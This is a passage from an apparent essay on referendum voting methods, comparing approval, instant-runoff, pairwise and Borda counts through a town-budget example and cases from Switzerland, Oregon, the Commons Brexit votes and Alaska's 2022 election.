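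Approving a second option can sometimes make a voter's favorite lose. In the last row of the table, F was winning with 47 votes. If 23 low spenders had wrongly believed that P was ahead and approved M as well, M would have won with 48. Without reliable polls, these voters could not tell whether approving M would stop P or make F lose.

Campaign leaders may make the decision harder. *The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (Nagel, 2007) describes two candidates who appeal to the same voters. Each wants these voters to approve both candidates, since that keeps out a third. But each would also gain if a few voters dropped the other. If both sides encourage this and enough voters comply, the third candidate wins. The dilemma is named after Aaron Burr, who tied with his running mate Thomas Jefferson in the American presidential election of 1800, when each elector cast two equal votes. Groups that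 campaign for rival budgets could face the same dilemma. A taxpayers' association that wants F could tell its members to leave out M, and the town would get P.

Voters who can mark only one option also face that danger, and they have fewer ways to avoid it. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) compares the two kinds of ballot when a majority is divided between two options and unsure which is better. In its model, approval voting lets that majority solve its coordination problem, but voting for one candidate does not, even with a run-off. This holds as long as not too many voters have directly opposed preferences.

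### How many options do people approve?

Evidence on how many options voters approve is limited, and the number depends on what is at stake. In Wagenaar's Dutch survey, respondents accepted an average of about two of the four options, but they had nothing to lose by accepting more. St. Louis uses approval voting to narrow the field for mayor. In the official results of its March 2025 primary, the four candidates received approval from about 68, 33, 25 and 14 percent of voters. That is an average of 1.4 approvals per voter, so no more than about two in five voters can have approved more than one candidate. The top two candidates went on to a second election, which gave voters another chance to choose between them and perhaps less reason to approve a fallback candidate in the primary.

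Approval voting can still differ from voting for a single candidate when voters approve close to one option each on average. Once the town's votes settle under Laslier's rule, its 100 voters cast 135 marks, or 1.35 each. The 65 centre voters and high spenders approve one option, and the 35 low spenders approve two. M wins because the low spenders make a second mark. To detect this effect, one would need to know which voters approve which pairs, which the average doesn't show.

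### Switzerland's ban on the double yes

Switzerland long had a related problem. Citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by petition (an initiative), and parliament can put a counter-proposal to the vote on the same day. A change needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. From 1892 until the reform of 1987, voters could say yes to the initiative, yes to the counter-proposal, or no to both, but a ballot with two yeses was invalid.

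Under that rule, the town would have kept F. Suppose M and P are the two proposals, the low spenders reject both, and everyone else says yes only to the one they prefer. P gets 40 yeses and M gets 25. Both fail, although 65 voters prefer M to F and 53 prefer P to F.

The Swiss Federal Council's 1984 message to parliament on reforming the voting procedure, *Botschaft über eine Neuregelung des Abstimmungsverfahrens für Volksinitiativen mit Gegenentwurf*, counted 13 consistent ways to rank an initiative, a counter-proposal and the existing law, with ties allowed. Voters could express four of them on the old ballot. Many who answered only one question thought the blank meant indifference, but it had the same effect as a no. Two cantons counted such ballots wrongly in November 1982.

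Between 1974 and 1977, voters rejected both the initiative and the counter-proposal on three subjects: health insurance, workers' participation in company decisions, and tenant protection. Critics blamed the rule against voting yes to both, but the Federal Council thought they were exaggerating. A split vote could explain a defeat only if a majority wanted change and both proposals sought the same kind of change. On workers' participation, the two camps did not agree that the proposals did so. Someone who votes for one reform may well prefer the existing law to the other reform.

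Under the proposed remedy, voters would answer three questions. The first two ask whether they prefer the initiative to the existing law and whether they prefer the counter-proposal to the existing law, and voters may answer yes to both. The third asks which they want if both pass. *Zweimal Ja zum «doppelten Ja»* (Rielle, 2010) reports that business associations objected that nobody could really want two measures at once and that the procedure would overwhelm voters. Supporters replied that a tax return was much more complicated. More than half the cantons already used a similar procedure. On 5 April 1987, 63.3 percent of voters approved the change, and only the cantons of Schwyz and Valais rejected it.

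Neighbouring Liechtenstein also adopted the double yes. Its government's *The "double yes"* explains that parliament could previously deliberately use counter-proposals against initiatives.

The Swiss ballot differs from ordinary approval voting in two ways. A yes always means that the voter prefers the proposal to the existing law, so voters do not have to set their own standard of acceptability. The deciding question also lets them approve two proposals and still say which they prefer. In the town, M would pass with 65 yeses and P with 53, and M would win the deciding question by 60 to 40.

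The new ballot still rewards some voters for hiding what they think. If the 40 high spenders say no to M, it gets only 25 yeses and fails. P passes with 53, and the deciding question no longer matters. The low spenders could stop this only if at least 26 of the 35 said yes to M, although they prefer F to it.

### What the double yes changed

Something like this may have happened on 28 November 2010, when the Swiss voted on an initiative to deport foreigners convicted of certain crimes. According to the official results, the initiative passed with 52.9 percent, and the milder counter-proposal failed with 45.8 percent. Yet on the deciding question, slightly more voters chose the counter-proposal than the initiative. The majorities formed a circle, with voters preferring the initiative to the existing law, the existing law to the counter-proposal, and the counter-proposal to the initiative.

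The Swiss People's Party, which launched the initiative, urged voters to reject the counter-proposal. Some of the party's supporters may have preferred the counter-proposal to no change but voted against it to protect the initiative. Others may have sincerely thought half a reform was worse than none. The vote totals fit either explanation. They also include people who rejected both proposals and then, as the rules allowed, used the deciding question to choose the one they disliked less. The result was still clear, because the deciding question counts only if both proposals pass.

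In *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, Bochsler (2009) found another circle in a November 2004 referendum in the canton of Bern, and argues that strategic voting may have caused it. Such circles are rare in practice. The old Swiss ballot could not have revealed one because it had no question comparing the two proposals.

The rule for the deciding question has also changed. Under the 1987 reform, if more voters preferred one proposal and more cantons preferred the other, neither took effect. Voters could therefore have approved both changes and got neither. Under the Swiss Constitution's *Procedure applicable to an initiative and counter-proposal*, in the version that voters adopted in September 2009, each proposal's percentage of the popular vote is added to its percentage of the cantons, and the proposal with the higher sum wins. The Federal Council had suggested this rule in 1984,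 but parliament removed it.

Letting voters approve more than one option does not by itself produce reform. In September 2002, Swiss voters could approve both an initiative and a counter-proposal on how to use the central bank's surplus gold, but they rejected both.

The vote of 8 March 2026 on cash shows more clearly what the second yes can do. An initiative called "Cash is freedom" and parliament's counter-proposal both obliged the authorities to keep cash available. The initiative would also have required a vote before any other currency replaced the franc, according to Bluewin's *What the cash referendum is about*. Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026) reports that more than 73 percent backed the counter-proposal and 45.6 percent the initiative. Only one proposal had passed, so the deciding question did not affect the result, but 62.63 percent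 preferred the counter-proposal, according to Šedová's *Swiss reject “cash initiative” but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply* (2026).

Assuming everyone answered all three questions, at least 19 percent of voters said yes to both proposals. Before 1987 they would have had to pick one. Between 36 and 63 percent of voters wanted the counter-proposal and preferred it to the initiative. If each supporter of change had voted only for their preferred proposal under the old rule, the counter-proposal might still have won, or it might have failed despite having the support of almost three quarters of the electorate. The published totals are not detailed enough to show which.

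### Oregon's four tax plans

Oregon tried something similar in May 1990, three years after its "safety net" stopped schools from closing. In an advisory ballot, voters said whether they wanted to change how the state paid for schools, then voted yes or no on each of four plans. According to the official returns, about 77 percent wanted a change, but none of the plans came near a majority.

| Plan | Yes |
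|---|---|
| New sales tax, ending school property taxes | 37% |
| New sales tax, reducing school property taxes | 34% |
| Higher income tax, reducing homeowners' school property taxes | 30% |
| Higher income tax, ending homeowners' school property taxes | 22% |

Supporters of change divided even though the ballot let them support all four plans. Some probably wanted lower property taxes without a new tax to replace them. The ballot did not offer that, and in November voters adopted a property tax cap that was not one of the four plans. Others may have withheld a yes from their second choice to help their first. Because the vote was advisory, nobody could be sure how much support a plan needed, so voters could not easily judge whether a second yes was worthwhile.

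Under the usual approval rule, the first plan would have won with 37 percent. But more than 60 percent had voted against it, and keeping the old system was also possible. An approval vote on several changes needs to either list keeping the current system as an option or require each change to beat it. Otherwise a town can adopt a change that most people think is worse than no change.

### Why no Brexit option won in the Commons

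The House of Commons used the second method in 2019, after twice rejecting the agreement that Prime Minister Theresa May had negotiated for leaving the European Union. In two rounds of "indicative votes", members of parliament (MPs) received a paper listing several options and could vote for or against as many as they liked. An option needed more ayes than noes. All eight failed on 27 March, and so did the four on the paper on 1 April. The official record gives these totals for the second round:

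| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 273 | 276 |
| Public vote on any agreement | 280 | 292 |
| "Common Market 2.0", with closer economic ties | 261 | 282 |
| Power for parliament to stop a departure without an agreement | 191 | 292 |

If the option with the most approvals had won, MPs would have chosen a public vote. The customs union came closest to a majority and would have passed if two MPs had switched from no to aye. These results don't show how MPs would have voted under a different rule, because the need for a majority affected their votes.

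In an ordinary approval vote, some option must win, so an MP who wanted a public vote but could tolerate a customs union would have had to consider that not approving the customs union might let something much worse win. When every option needs a majority, withholding approval may just mean that nothing passes, which appeals to anyone who expects a better result from delay. MPs who wanted a public vote could hope that continued deadlock would bring one about, while those who wanted to leave without an agreement could hope that time would run out. Both groups could sincerely vote against a customs union because each preferred what it thought would follow the defeat, although they could not all have been right about what that would be.

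The same thing happens in the town. If the most approved budget always wins and voters approve only their first choices, P wins with 40 votes, so the low spenders have a strong reason to approve M. If a budget also needs a majority to replace the fallback, P's 40 votes are not enough. The town keeps F, and the low spenders can safely refuse to compromise. But if the 13 centre voters who prefer P to F also approve P, it gets 53 votes, and the low spenders again have a strong reason to approve M.

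A majority requirement therefore weakens the incentive to compromise, especially for people who like the fallback or expect to gain from deadlock, but doesn't remove it. Support for Common Market 2.0 rose from fewer than 190 votes in March to 261 five days later, after some options had dropped out and Labour had told its MPs to support it. That was still not enough, and MPs continued to disagree about what would happen if every option failed. The requirement usefully prevented the House from endorsing a plan that more MPs opposed than supported. But it also meant that MPs had to compare each option with an undefined fallback, which each of them could imagine differently.

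## Does instant-runoff voting free voters from choosing the lesser evil?

Low spenders who approved both F and M could not show that they preferred F. A ranked ballot lets them put F first, M second and P last. Under instant-runoff voting, officials start by counting first choices. If no option has more than half, they remove the one with the fewest and pass each of its ballots to the next option the voter ranked. They repeat this until one option has a majority of the ballots still in the count.

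Instant-runoff voting solves part of the lesser-evil problem. Suppose the town's ballot also listed a budget of 10, and five of the 40 high spenders liked it best. If those five voted for it on a single-mark ballot, P would have only 35 votes and would tie with F. Under instant-runoff voting, they can safely rank it first, because it drops out with five votes and their ballots move to P.

Ranking additional options also cannot hurt the options ranked above them because, as Baltz (2025) notes in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, a ranking has no effect until every option above it has been eliminated. Approval voting lacks this guarantee, which is called later-no-harm.

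Stettner, in *Ranked choice voting makes ballot measures better*, concludes that people can vote honestly in referendums with several options, because a vote for a favourite that cannot win will count for the next choice. The town's low spenders are a counterexample to this argument, which Stettner made for FairVote:

| | F | M | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| After M drops out | 47 | – | 53 |

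P beats F by 53 to 47, as in the yes/no vote. All 75 voters who like F or P best ranked M second, but those second choices are never counted. F, the low spenders' favourite, outlasts M but then loses to P, so their ballots never transfer to M.

Now suppose six of the 35 low spenders rank M first and F second. The first count is P 40, M 31 and F 29. F is eliminated, its 29 ballots move to M, and M wins by 60 to 40. The six avoid the budget they like least, but only by ranking their favourite second, so a ranked ballot can still press voters to choose the lesser evil. The pressure is weaker than on a single-mark ballot, where 16 low spenders had to vote for M instead of F. But the six still have to realise that F would lose to P, that M would beat P, and that M will finish last in the first count unless they switch.

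High spenders who foresee this could try to keep F in the count by ranking it first. If two do so, M and F tie for last place with 31 each. If three do, M drops out, but F and P then tie at 50. If four do, F beats P by 51 to 49, the result high spenders like least. To succeed, they would need almost perfect knowledge of everyone else's ballots and a tie to break in their favor.

### When does the compromise survive?

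In a second electorate, F has 30 first places, M has 36 and P has 34. F drops out, its supporters' ballots move to M, and M wins by 66 to 34. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, give the general condition. When one of three options is a Condorcet winner, instant-runoff voting elects it unless it has the fewest first places. If it survives the first count, it wins, because it beats either rival one-to-one. More than a third of the first places guarantees survival, and a smaller share is enough if one rival has even fewer.

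In the second electorate, no group can gain by misreporting its rankings. Only 34 voters prefer P to M, and they cannot reduce M's 36 first places, so M cannot finish last. If the final round is between M and P, the other 66 voters elect M. For the same reason, the 30 voters who prefer F to M cannot elect F.

The method also never elects an option that would lose to each of the others one-to-one, because the winner has to beat one of them in the last round. F is such an option in the town of 100, so it cannot win under instant-runoff voting if voters rank honestly, though an approval ballot could elect it even when everyone voted sincerely.

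The compromise's chances also depend on how bad the fallback is. In the setter model, a proposer facing a fallback q asks for 10 − q, and the compromise M stays at 5. A voter ranks M first if their favourite budget is within (5 − q)/2 of 5.

| Fallback | Proposal | Voters who rank M first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | favourites from 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 2 | 8 | favourites from 3.5 to 6.5 |
| 4 | 6 | favourites from 4.5 to 5.5 |

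A worse fallback therefore makes the compromise, M, more likely to avoid elimination. If almost nobody wants the fallback, as when an Oregon district faced the closure of its schools, the count would probably eliminate it first, leaving M and the proposal, P. M is most likely to be eliminated when the fallback is mild, but P is then closer to M, so the median voter loses less if P wins.

This assumes that the proposer keeps asking for the largest budget that would pass a yes/no vote. With M on the ballot, she might offer 7 instead of 10. That would take first-choice votes from M and could eliminate it. Even then, the median voter would prefer a budget of 7 to one of 10.

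### Alaska, August 2022

In the 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, the instant-runoff count eliminated a Condorcet winner. It was the state's first election under the method, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026). The main candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) compiled the rankings from the state's ballot data.

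| First choice | Ballots | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 |

Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But on the same ballots, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

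Many of Palin's supporters were in the position of the town's low spenders. More than 34,000 of them ranked Begich second and got Peltola, whom they liked least. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Begich would have won if 5,400 of these voters had ranked him first. The table above shows that 2,582 of them, about one in thirteen, would have been enough. The group would also have got a better result if 5,400 of them had stayed at home, because Palin would then have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

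Extra support could also have made Peltola lose. If 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated, and Peltola would have lost to Begich. Gaining votes cannot make an option lose in a yes/no vote under majority rule.

Peltola still had a reasonable claim to the seat, with almost 22,000 more first-choice votes than Begich. McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often tolerate a winner with the fewest first-choice votes. Foley objects to compromise candidates for a similar reason.

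An approval ballot might not have helped Begich either. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used the ballot records to estimate who would have won under other methods. Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting. Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals advance to an automatic runoff.

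### How often does the count remove the compromise?

Results like Alaska's are rare. In 2022 Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one other American case, the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Their later study collected 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, report that instant-runoff voting fails to elect a Condorcet winner 1.1 percent of the time, which would be two elections in 182.

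They give a higher rate, 3.8 percent, for elections in which some group of voters could have got a winner they preferred by moving that candidate to first place. That would be seven elections out of 182. Voters therefore have a reason to desert their favourite more often than a Condorcet winner is eliminated, though this is still unusual.

Larger collections of elections show similar results. *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, covers about 4,000 ranked elections, roughly half of them political. In the overwhelming majority, instant-runoff voting chose the same winner as pairwise methods, which always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American elections, so a scarcity of such winners does not explain the agreement.

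McCune and Wilson reduced 325 Australian, 1,128 Scottish and 401 American elections to their last three candidates and searched them for weak winners. Many voters had ranked only one of the three, so the researchers filled in those ballots to match the rankings of people with the same first choice. The winner then had more last-place rankings than either rival in 2.7 percent of the American elections and 5.9 percent of the Australian ones. The researchers also identified two more elections in which a Condorcet winner lost: a 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a 2021 council election in Moab, Utah.

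Their simulations suggest that polarisation makes bad results more likely. In one model, voters clustered at opposite ends of two issues, and 35 percent of them ranked only one candidate. The candidate furthest from the voters on average won 21.2 percent of the simulated elections. When voters clustered around the centre on both issues, the furthest candidate won 0.5 percent.

The low rates in real elections may therefore understate the danger in a referendum. The collections cover mainly elections for office, and many of those had a strong leader and no squeezed compromise. Hostage-style votes are different, because people usually start looking for a better ballot when many voters dislike both options. If the proposal and the fallback each have a large, loyal following, the compromise may well get the fewest first-choice votes. This isn't inevitable, as the stricter amended act in Wagenaar's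 Dutch survey showed.

### Does strategic voting pay?

An honest ranking can backfire, but voters have little reason to abandon it if this seldom happens or does them little harm. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki summarise their 2024 *Journal of Politics* article, which measured this incentive using the preferences of about 220,000 voters in 160 election surveys. For each voter, they calculated how much better the best vote would be than an honest one, given what the voter expected other people to do. They varied how precise these expectations were and how many other voters were strategic.

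When voters had fairly precise expectations and few others voted strategically, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times larger on a single-mark ballot than under instant-runoff voting. The gap widened when expectations were vaguer and strategic voting was more common.

When voters had precise expectations and everyone else voted honestly, a larger share of them could gain by voting strategically under instant-runoff voting than on a single-mark ballot, though each gained less. Most of these opportunities disappeared when voters were less certain or others also voted strategically. A low spender who doesn't know whether M will finish last, or whether F could beat P, has reason to hesitate before demoting F.

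Baltz finds a smaller difference between the two methods. In simulations with simplified electorates, a single ballot had a similar chance of changing the winner under each. Under instant-runoff voting, a ballot can change the winner by helping an option it ranks or by changing which option is eliminated. If F and M were about to tie for last place in the town's vote, one more honest ballot for F could eliminate M and let P win.

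The two findings are compatible because Baltz compares casting a ballot with abstaining, while Eggers and Nowacki compare the best ballot with an honest one. A vote can be just as likely to decide the result and still give voters less reason to misstate their preferences.

Parties and campaign groups can coordinate many ballots, so resistance to manipulation by groups matters too. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) examines about 21,000 sets of rankings based on data from Netflix and FairVote. In 94 percent of the sets from one source and 96 percent from the other, one option had more than an equal share of first places whichever rivals remained. With three options, this means more than a third of all first places and a majority against each rival. M meets both conditions in the second electorate, where no group could gain by misreporting. In the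 original town, M beats each rival but has only a quarter of the first places.

*The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) cites research showing that opportunities for manipulation are rare in most settings and hard to work out, which encourages honest voting. This is convincing for the high spenders' trick of ranking F first, which fails if one person too many joins in, but less so for the low spenders. A campaign could tell them to rank M first to stop P, and extra recruits would not spoil the plan. The incentive to manipulate may be small on average, but it can be strong and easy to act on for voters whose compromise option would otherwise be eliminated early.

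### Three referendums that ranked the status quo

In New Zealand's first flag referendum, voters ranked only new designs, but at least three other ranked referendums also listed the existing arrangement. In those three, the option with the most first choices won.

| Referendum | Turnout | First choices for existing arrangement | First-choice leader | Leader's share in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
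| Australia 1977, national song | 90.5% | 18.6% | Advance Australia Fair, 43.4% | 65.2% |
| Jersey 2013, parliament | 26% | 19.5% | Option B, 40.9% | 55.0% |
| Guernsey 2018, elections | 45.1% | 24.6% | Option A, 37.5% | 52.5% |

Counting only these first choices would have produced the same winners. The ranked ballot may still have changed which options voters put first, since supporters of weak options had less reason to abandon them.

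Australians had the least at stake when they voted on a national song on 21 May 1977. The vote was voluntary, but it took place on the same day as constitutional referendums, which helps to explain the high turnout, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *National song poll*. About 11 percent of the ballots were invalid. The tune of "Advance Australia Fair" received 4,415,642 votes after two of the four songs had dropped out (PM Transcripts, *Tune for a National Song*, 1977). One of those two was "God Save the Queen", which would remain the national anthem for royal occasions whatever the result, so its supporters had little reason to fear defeat.

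Jersey held a referendum with three options for the makeup of its parliament. Options A and B would both have cut it from 49 members to 42 and created six large electoral districts, but A would have removed the parish constables from parliament and B would have kept them. Option C was no change. The Government of Jersey's *Referendum on the States Assembly composition* gives the first count as 6,581 for A, 6,804 for B and 3,239 for C. When C was eliminated, 1,386 of its ballots went to B and 126 to A. The other 1,727, more than half, ranked neither. B won by 8,190 to 6,707, though the result was not binding, as the BBC reported in *Jersey electoral referendum*.

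B was a compromise in that it kept the constables but changed much of the rest of the system. It had the most first choices, so it was never at risk of early removal. But the published rounds don't show whether a majority preferred it to no change (C). That depends on how A's supporters ranked B and C, which officials didn't need to count. Instant-runoff voting compares a reform directly with the status quo only if both reach the last round.

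Guernsey's five options in October 2018 were a single island-wide district (A), the existing system (B), a hybrid that kept some district representation (C), four large districts (D), and rolling island-wide elections every two years (E). The parliament had promised to follow the result if turnout reached 40 percent. Guernsey Press' *Island-wide voting wins in final round of counting* (2018) gives every round:

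| Round | A | B | C | D | E | No remaining choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,304 | 3,486 | 3,760 | 672 | 940 | – |
| 2 | 5,390 | 3,761 | 3,914 | – | 1,004 | 93 |
| 3 | 5,755 | 3,898 | 4,220 | – | – | 289 |
| 4 | 6,017 | – | 5,448 | – | – | 2,697 |

D and E were also the only options without an official campaign group, according to the States of Guernsey's *Referendum on Guernsey's Electoral System*.

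The people who wanted no change could have decided the result. When B was eliminated, 1,228 of its ballots moved to C and 262 to A, but 2,408 ranked neither. A won by 569 votes. If about 900 of those 2,408 voters had ranked A or C, and had split the same way as B's other supporters, C would have won. They may have had no preference between the two reforms, or they may not have wanted to support any change. A ranked ballot lets voters refuse to name a lesser evil, but they then have no say if the last round is between the two options they left out.

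The existing system never faced A head-to-head. To overtake A in a final round, it would have needed about 72 percent of C's 4,220 ballots. That would have been impossible if C's supporters had stopped ranking as often as B's did, so A probably had enough support to beat the existing system. This is not certain, because the published totals do not show the second choices of C's supporters.

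## Do pairwise and points counts protect a compromise better?

Guernsey's ballots contained enough information to compare island-wide voting with the existing system, but officials had no reason to make that comparison. A pairwise count compares every pair of options by counting how many voters ranked each above the other. Seven options require 21 comparisons, but each voter still fills in only one ranking (Levin and Nalebuff 1995, *An Introduction to Vote-Counting Schemes*).

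In the town of 100 voters, M beats P by 60 to 40 and F by 65 to 35. A pairwise count therefore elects M if everyone ranks honestly, although instant-runoff voting eliminated it.

The same result holds for any numbers as long as preferences are single-peaked. Suppose M is the listed option that the median voter likes best. The median voter and everyone with a lower favourite form a majority that prefers M to any larger budget. The median voter and everyone with a higher favourite form a majority that prefers M to any smaller budget, so no other option on the list can beat M. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that there may be a tie at the top when the number of voters is even.

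The argument holds no matter how bad the fallback is, so the proposer gains nothing from a worse fallback when M is on the ballot and voters' honest rankings are counted pairwise.

### Ranking the compromise last

The 40 high spenders already rank P above M, so they cannot improve P's result against M. But they can keep P first and falsely rank F above M. If all 40 do this, F beats M by 75 to 25. M still beats P, and P still beats F by 53 to 47. These majorities form a cycle, so the town needs a further rule to choose a winner.

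One such rule, minimax, elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

| Option | Worst defeat, honest ballots | Worst defeat, M falsely ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| F | 30 votes, to M | 6 votes, to P |
| M | none | 50 votes, to F |
| P | 20 votes, to M | 20 votes, to M |

F wins, which is the result the high spenders like least. They would do no better if fewer of them ranked falsely. M still wins with up to 17 false rankings, M and F tie with 18, and F wins with 19 or more. P never wins, because it always loses to M by 20 votes, while F loses to P by only six. The low spenders cannot gain by ranking M last either, because that can only help P. Under minimax, no group in this town can get a result it prefers by misreporting its rankings.

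Other towns are less secure. In a second invented example, P is more popular and few people want the fallback:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | P, M, F |
| 20 | M, P, F |
| 15 | M, F, P |
| 20 | F, M, P |

On honest ballots, M beats P by 55 to 45 and F by 80 to 20. If the 45 high spenders all rank M last, F beats M by 65 to 35, and P beats F by the same score. P then wins because its only loss is by 10 votes, while M and F each lose by 30. P would still win if only 36 of the 45 did this. The low spenders could make M win if 11 of them ranked it above F, but they would again be voting for the lesser evil.

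The tactic worked here because P lost narrowly to M and beat F comfortably. If a proposer asks for the largest budget that could pass a yes/no vote, her proposal usually beats the fallback by very little, so her supporters would risk electing the fallback if they tried the tactic. The tactic is more likely to work with a more moderate proposal.

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) proves a condition under which minimax and several related rules are safe from false ranking. With three options and single-peaked preferences, the condition is that the compromise has more first choices than either rival. The original town doesn't meet this condition but is still safe, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

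The rule for resolving cycles also matters. Some methods elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise use instant-runoff voting. This combination doesn't always stop the tactic, although *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes it as invulnerable. It protects M in the second town, where the instant-runoff count removes F and M then beats P. But in the original town, the high spenders can use the tactic to elect P. Once 16 of them rank M last, there is a cycle, the instant-runoff count removes M, and P beats F by 53 to 47.

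Durand also measured how often groups could manipulate different methods, using rankings based on Netflix ratings and real elections. Instant-runoff voting was the most resistant, and groups could manipulate it in fewer than 12 percent of the Netflix cases, whatever the number of options. With three options, minimax was about as vulnerable as a single-mark ballot.

These rates do not show how much harm the manipulation does. On a single-mark ballot, low spenders may vote strategically to elect a compromise that honest voting would defeat. If an honest pairwise count would elect a Condorcet winner, any successful manipulation replaces it with an option that a majority likes less. Pairwise counts therefore give the compromise its best chance when people vote honestly, but a well-organised minority may be able to remove that advantage.

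### How common are cycles?

Cycles can also arise from honest votes, as in the example of the three bridges, but they are rare in elections. Besides the two American elections without a Condorcet winner, *BallotRank* found 14 among 1,070 Scottish council elections and none among 328 Australian elections.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. They converted people's ratings of parties or candidates into rankings and found only one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election. The cycle disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for groups underrepresented in the survey.

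One of the American exceptions was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Whoever won, a majority of those who expressed a preference would have preferred one of the others. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes this as the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate. Minimax would elect Hutchinson, who also won the official instant-runoff count after officials corrected an error that had made Resnick the winner.

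Close results do not necessarily make a cycle likely. In the survey on the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. D66 also beat the Greens. A cycle would have appeared if the Greens had beaten D66 with the other two results unchanged, or if both close results had been reversed. A few extra respondents could have reversed both only if nearly all of them had ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only about 5 percent of the sample chose that order. Fewer than 20 percent ranked D66 last among the three. D66 was the Condorcet winner among all the parties in the survey, although it received only 12 percent of the vote in the election.

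Cycles are more common in other kinds of data. About 26 percent of the 22,309 online polls in *BallotRank* had no Condorcet winner. Many of these polls had few voters and a long list of options. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) also treats rankings from outside politics as elections. In its data, 86 percent of all elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 percent of those that ranked cities did.

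It is unclear where referendums fall in this range. They resemble national elections in having many voters and usually few options. But the options may not lie along a familiar political line, and at least two Swiss votes have produced cycles, including the 2010 vote on deportation. A law on referendums with several options should therefore include a rule for resolving cycles, even if officials seldom have to use it.

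### Points for every rank

A Borda count needs no separate rule for cycles. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. On the town's honest ballots, M gets 125 points, P gets 93 and F gets 82. Few voters rank M first, but all the others rank it second.

False ranking cannot elect P in the original town under this method either. If 22 or more high spenders rank M last, F wins. But in the second town, 26 high spenders can elect P by ranking M last, compared with 36 under minimax.

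The proposer has another way to win, even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose she adds a copy of P with a small, needless fee, so every voter ranks it directly below P. With four options, the ranks earn three, two, one and no points.

| Option | Original ballot | Ballot with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| M | 125 | 185 |
| P | 93 | 193 |
| F | 82 | 129 |
| Copy of P | – | 93 |

P now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about P, M or F, and nobody likes the copy best. An option's Borda total is the number of votes it would receive across one-on-one votes against each rival, so P gains 100 points because everyone prefers it to the copy. M gains only 60 because the 40 high spenders prefer the copy to M.

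The trick works only if at least 93 of the 100 voters rank P above the copy. If the proposer instead added a genuine alternative that half the town preferred to P, P would get only 143 points and M would still win. M's supporters could also retaliate by adding an inferior copy of M. M would then lead P by 285 to 233, but the town would have to vote on five options, including two added only to earn points for others.

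The economist Nicolaus Tideman used a related trick at age 12, when running for class treasurer against a girl called Michelle. Tideman also nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. A similar candidate takes votes from the original on a single-mark ballot, but in a Borda count an inferior copy adds to the original's points.

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) proposed a test that covers both cases. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with them. A method is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a clone wins, or which other option wins if none does.

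| Method | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Independent of clones |
|---|---|---|
| Single mark | no | no |
| Approval | no | only if voters consider the clones equal |
| Instant runoff | no | yes, apart from some ties |
| Borda | no | no |
| Minimax | yes | only if clones come in pairs |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes |

Larger groups of clones can defeat a compromise under minimax. Suppose the town replaces M with three similar versions, and voters' preferences among them form a cycle in which each version loses to another by more than 30 votes. P loses to all three versions by 20 votes each, while F loses to each by 30. Minimax then elects P because its worst defeat is the smallest.

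Tideman designed ranked pairs to avoid such results. The method goes through the pairwise victories from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. The winner is the option with no accepted victory against it. In the example with three versions of M, one of them wins. The original method could still fail in a few cases involving ties. Zavist and Tideman fixed these with a tie-breaking rule in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (1989).

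### The case for a preferendum

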